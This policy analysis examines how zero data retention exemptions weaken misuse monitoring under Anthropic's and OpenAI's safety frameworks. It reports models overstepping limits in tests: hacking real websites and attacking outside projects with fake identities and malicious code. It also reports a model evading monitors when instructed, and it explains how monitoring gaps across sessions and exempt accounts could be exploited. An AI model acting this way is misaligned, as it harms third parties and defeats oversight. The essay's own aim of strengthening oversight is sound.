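Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic plans to use classifiers, access controls for users who are exempt from those classifiers, attacks by its own testers, bug bounties and threat intelligence. Classifiers work in real time, but threat intelligence depends partly on stored content, as many of the campaigns described earlier show.

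Anthropic also recommends that every developer at this level use restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations of the usage rules. The "and/or" means a developer could meet the standard with strong real-time blocking and no log. The passage doesn't mention data retention or exempt customers. In the same table, Anthropic promises comprehensive logs only of its own AI development.

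On this reading, zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't break the framework's plan for these weapons, provided the classifiers are good enough by themselves. But the classifiers also benefit from stored data. *Provision record*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says it will update the classifiers with data from its "asynchronous monitoring system", among other sources. Exempt customers therefore get classifiers that other customers' logs helped to improve. If attackers found a new way around the classifiers and used it only through exempt accounts, Anthropic would have to learn about it from testers, bug bounties or a tip.

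Anthropic's safety framework doesn't include offensive hacking among its four threat models or set a threshold for it, as ai.rud.is points out, even though much of the company's case for data retention is about hacking. thezvi thinks this omission is odd. Anthropic can therefore exempt a customer from logging on a model with strong hacking abilities without violating the framework. This makes the framework easier for Anthropic to follow but less useful to an approver worried about cyberattacks.

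As part of its work under the framework, Anthropic set itself the goal of writing an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards. It announced on 2 April 2026 that the report was finished. The 30-day rule took effect about ten weeks later.

### What temporary ZDR does to the word "essential"

Anthropic made its strongest argument for stored data in its risk report of 14 August 2026. In a sentence quoted by Axios, it called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". On 1 September, Anthropic added that it was "not sufficient to run automated analysis on each interaction separately" and then discard the data. In the same announcement, it offered eligible customers that arrangement, as temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

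Anthropic still applies its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers who take the offer. But until a customer moves to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the only substitute for reviewing stored content appears to be Anthropic's selection of which customers get the offer.

Some of Anthropic's own evidence suggests that this gap matters. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's risk report describes attackers who used a compromised account or API key against the customer's own systems, staff or clients, several of whom Anthropic caught only by looking across many requests. Vetting a customer carefully does not stop an attacker who already has that customer's account or key.

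The report also describes real-time checks failing without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. They had 133 million such chats (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*), and about 50,000 people were involved. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could check them with a newer model. Excluding its own testers' work, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. If the same fault had affected customers with ZDR, Anthropic would have had no transcripts to check.

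thezvi describes a similar case in Anthropic's own testing, where an evaluation ran 141,006 times with internet access it wasn't supposed to have. In three incidents, the model hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review. So besides helping to catch patient attackers, stored data lets a developer find out what happened while a safeguard it trusted wasn't working.

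Temporary ZDR has a reasonable defence, since retention could be essential for Anthropic's customers as a whole without being essential for every one of them. The arrangement is temporary, excludes the Mythos models and mostly covers eligible customers' internal applications. Anthropic had also found little misuse of these models by then. In its September threat report, which covers cases up to August, Anthropic lists only one case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, an attempt to copy the model's abilities.

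I think this defence is plausible, but it replaces the original claim. In August Anthropic argued that it needed the logs to detect sophisticated attacks. By September it was arguing, in effect, that it could do without them for a selected group of customers for a few months at an acceptable risk. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the evidence this second claim needs, such as how many customers have temporary ZDR, how much traffic they send, and how Anthropic decided they were safe enough.

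Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, since Anthropic had predicted that the rule would hurt its business. Both can be true, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

The August risk ratings also don't show whether Anthropic's safety framework holds for exempt customers, because the report covers events only up to 15 July, when every Fable user had to accept the log. Anthropic can first assess the arrangement in its next risk report, and an approver should check whether it does so separately from ordinary traffic.

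### GPT-6 Astra under ZDR

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and kept ZDR available to eligible customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

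OpenAI says it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment", which covers every request in which the model uses tools, for example to run code or browse the web. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action before continuing, while in the API the task stops. This monitoring is probably compatible with ZDR, because software can run the checks during the task and then discard the text.

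OpenAI's *Safety overview* and *Path to Astra* don't mention ZDR, but readers can infer most of what changes for exempt customers from the company's other statements about them.

| Safeguard OpenAI describes for Astra | Does it need stored content? | What probably happens under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | No | No change |
| Real-time safety classifiers | No | They continue, with additional blocks for some models |
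| Misalignment monitoring of tasks that use tools | Not within one task | It can stop the task, but OpenAI's staff can't read what happened |
| Stricter refusals for accounts OpenAI considers higher risk | It needs some history | Scores and safety signals may be enough |
| Offline detection and disruption of attackers | Mostly | Private Safety Processing partly replaces it, once the customer has it |

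OpenAI's misalignment monitoring has no human reviewers for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Inside OpenAI, the system pages people who can look at a task and stop it. OpenAI says the external version parallels the internal one, but it can't fully do so for ZDR customers, because OpenAI's staff aren't allowed to read their content even after a flag. If the monitor stops a ZDR customer's agent, only the customer can find out whether the agent was doing something wrong, and only if the customer kept its own logs. OpenAI warns that the monitor may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

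The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as bypassing access controls without asking. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 agent tasks a day would have about six a day to investigate. The real number could be quite different, because these were simulated tasks from one company and OpenAI may use a different threshold for stopping customers' work.

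OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra's written reasoning contains less information that could incriminate the model, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could often catch highly destructive behavior from the model's actions alone, but that subtle sabotage can look like an honest mistake. Under ordinary ZDR, the monitor can check an ambiguous case only once.

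Behaviour spread over several sessions is even harder to detect. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its methods included using fake identities and making helpful contributions to build trust before submitting malicious code. If an agent did this over a week of separate sessions, a monitor that kept no data between sessions might record the first step only as a useful bug fix.

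Under zero data retention, the monitoring claim mostly holds within a single task but much less so across tasks. Customers should ask whether the monitor can see the model's reasoning from earlier steps, because they generally don't receive that reasoning in full and so can't send it back.

OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards against deliberate misuse, including offline detection, which ZDR removes. The replacement, Private Safety Processing, only began its phased rollout on 22 September, after Astra's release. In August, OpenAI said its existing ZDR-compatible checks evaluated each interaction individually. So apart from early testers, exempt customers who used Astra in its first 19 days seem to have had a Critical model without monitoring of content across requests, and some may have gone without it for longer.

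OpenAI had other reasons to think this was safe. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't include any further blocking by classifiers. OpenAI also limits Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and to approved defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary ZDR customers get a version that refuses much of the work that led to the Critical rating.

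The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access as possible safeguards against malicious users, and described usage monitoring as a combination of automated and human detection. OpenAI can argue that robustness and trust make up for weaker monitoring of exempt customers. This argument is fairly good for robustness, where OpenAI has published test results, but weaker for trust, because OpenAI doesn't publish its criteria for granting zero data retention.

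A customer with both Daybreak Blue and zero data retention is the main concern, because it would have fewer blocks and less monitoring. Anthropic doesn't currently allow zero data retention for customers whose cyber blocks it has relaxed. An approver should ask OpenAI whether it allows the combination, and check OpenAI's technical white paper for how many attacks Private Safety Processing catches.

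### The other four frameworks

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also have safety frameworks. The descriptions below cover the versions they published in 2025, so an approver should check the current wording.

Microsoft listed abuse monitoring among its safeguards, but said it would monitor in line with its product terms. Since Microsoft lets approved customers modify that monitoring, a framework worded this way probably already allows for the exemption. Such a promise is hard to break, and readers can learn little from it. It would be more useful to know whether Microsoft approves exemptions differently for its most capable models, which it has said it may do.

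Google DeepMind included misuse detection among its possible safeguards and required a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. Google Cloud doesn't log prompts to most of its own models for customers with a Master Agreement, including many of its largest. A safety case that relies on Google being able to review suspicious prompts would be wrong for all of these customers, so an approver should ask whether it covers them separately.

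Amazon's and xAI's frameworks rely more on filtering the model's inputs and outputs. An exemption barely affects this filtering, so these frameworks easily pass the second step of the test. But their exempt customers aren't necessarily safer than other companies' exempt customers, because a framework that never relied on stored data may miss attacks that a log would reveal.

### When a hosting cloud runs the checks

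A framework belongs to the company that developed the model, but another company may do the monitoring.

| Model and route | Developer whose framework covers it | Who runs the checks | What that company keeps by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, bought from OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Log for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | OpenAI | Microsoft | Log, probably for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock | OpenAI | AWS | Flagged traffic for up to 30 days |
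| Astra on Google Cloud | OpenAI | Google Cloud | All traffic for up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS | All traffic for 30 days |
| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | All traffic for at least 30 days |

The same developer's models can thus have quite different monitoring depending on where a customer buys them. Anthropic addresses this more directly than OpenAI does, saying that its policies for Covered Models "follow the model" onto every cloud platform. But Anthropic doesn't see the content on Bedrock, so it relies on AWS to apply those policies there. The same will be true of EFS, which AWS and Google operate for the versions of Claude that they run.

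OpenAI's promise for Astra covers "our external deployment", which may or may not include copies of the model that other companies host. The monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, so a hosting cloud would have to run OpenAI's monitor or build something equivalent. In *Safety overview*, OpenAI doesn't say which clouds do this. A customer that buys Astra through a hosting cloud should get written confirmation of whether that cloud does, because the host's documentation may describe only its ordinary abuse monitoring.

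When a developer has a say in exemptions, as with some models on Bedrock and Google Cloud, it can at least track which customers are exempt from the safeguards its framework describes. Microsoft itself handles exemption applications for the OpenAI models it hosts. OpenAI may have privately agreed on criteria with Microsoft, but outsiders can't tell.

A developer could fix much of this by publishing what it requires of every host. The list should include the classifiers the host must run, the retention period, the conditions for an exemption, and how quickly the host must report confirmed misuse. Without a reporting requirement, a host could ban an attacker while the developer continued to serve the same person directly.

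### A thousand attempts

Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a model in a year. Real-time checks stop 800. Review of stored data stops half of the remaining 200, so 100 succeed.

Now suppose 10% of attempts come through exempt accounts, where there is no stored data to review. Those 100 attempts face only the real-time checks, and 20 succeed. Of the other 900, 180 get past the real-time checks and 90 of those succeed, bringing the total to 110. In general, if a share *x* of attempts comes through exempt accounts, 100 + 100*x* succeed.

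| Share of attempts through exempt accounts | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 10% | 110 |
| 50% | 150 |
| All | 200 |

The number of successes an exemption adds depends on exempt customers' share of the attempts, not their share of ordinary traffic. If exempt banks and hospitals sent 40% of all requests but only 1% of the attempts, the exemption would add one success. If exempt customers sent 2% of requests, but one of them was a reseller that attackers preferred, half of the attempts might come through it and the exemption would add 50 successes. A provider therefore can't defend its policy by saying that few customers are exempt.

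The share of attempts made through exempt customers' accounts can also rise once attackers learn where monitoring is weakest. An attacker with two stolen keys, one exempt and one not, has a good reason to use the exempt one if they can tell which it is. An estimate of that share made before the exemption existed would probably be too low.

The assumption that stored-data review stops half of the remaining attempts is somewhat generous. In the tests described earlier, adding memory to a monitor caught between about a quarter and just over half of the attacks that the monitor had missed without it. If stored-data review stops only a quarter, 150 attempts succeed with no exempt accounts and 155 succeed when 10% of attempts come through them. The exemption matters less when the log is less useful, but more attempts succeed even with no exempt accounts.

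By the same arithmetic, stricter real-time blocking would fully make up for the missing log if it stopped 90% of attempts through exempt accounts instead of 80%, because 10% would then succeed in both groups. But it would also interrupt more innocent exempt customers. If half of all attempts came through exempt accounts, and a system like Private Safety Processing or EFS caught 40% of what got past the real-time checks on those accounts, 110 attempts would succeed instead of 150.

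This analysis treats every success as equally bad. Ten more phishing campaigns on top of 100 is a modest increase, but even one more success with a weapon that could kill thousands of people could matter more than everything else in the table. In that case, an approver should be much less willing to accept without evidence that *x* is small.

### How a provider could show that vetting works

The best defence of exemptions is that vetting keeps *x* small. This has to be true for people using stolen keys and for resellers' users, as well as for the customers themselves.

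Known cases of misuse aren't enough to show whether vetting works, but the new monitoring systems could help. When a customer moves from ordinary zero data retention to EFS or Private Safety Processing, the provider starts checking patterns it couldn't see before. If vetting works, these customers should produce fewer confirmed serious alerts than ordinary customers of a similar size in the same industry. OpenAI could publish that comparison fairly easily from the alerts it receives, though it would need customers' help to confirm which were real. Anthropic would depend even more on what customers report.

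The comparison would need many customers. If a provider monitored 200 formerly exempt customers for a year and found no serious misuse, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate would still be about 1.5% a year, assuming the provider detected every case. With 3,000 customers, the bound would fall to about 0.1%.

A provider could also test its vetting directly by hiring people to apply for an exemption through a front company or to obtain exempt access from a reseller. It could plant decoy keys too, by setting up some accounts that look exempt and others that look ordinary, leaking keys to both where thieves search, and seeing which they use. Since the provider would own the decoy accounts, it could log everything the thieves did with them without reading any customer's data.
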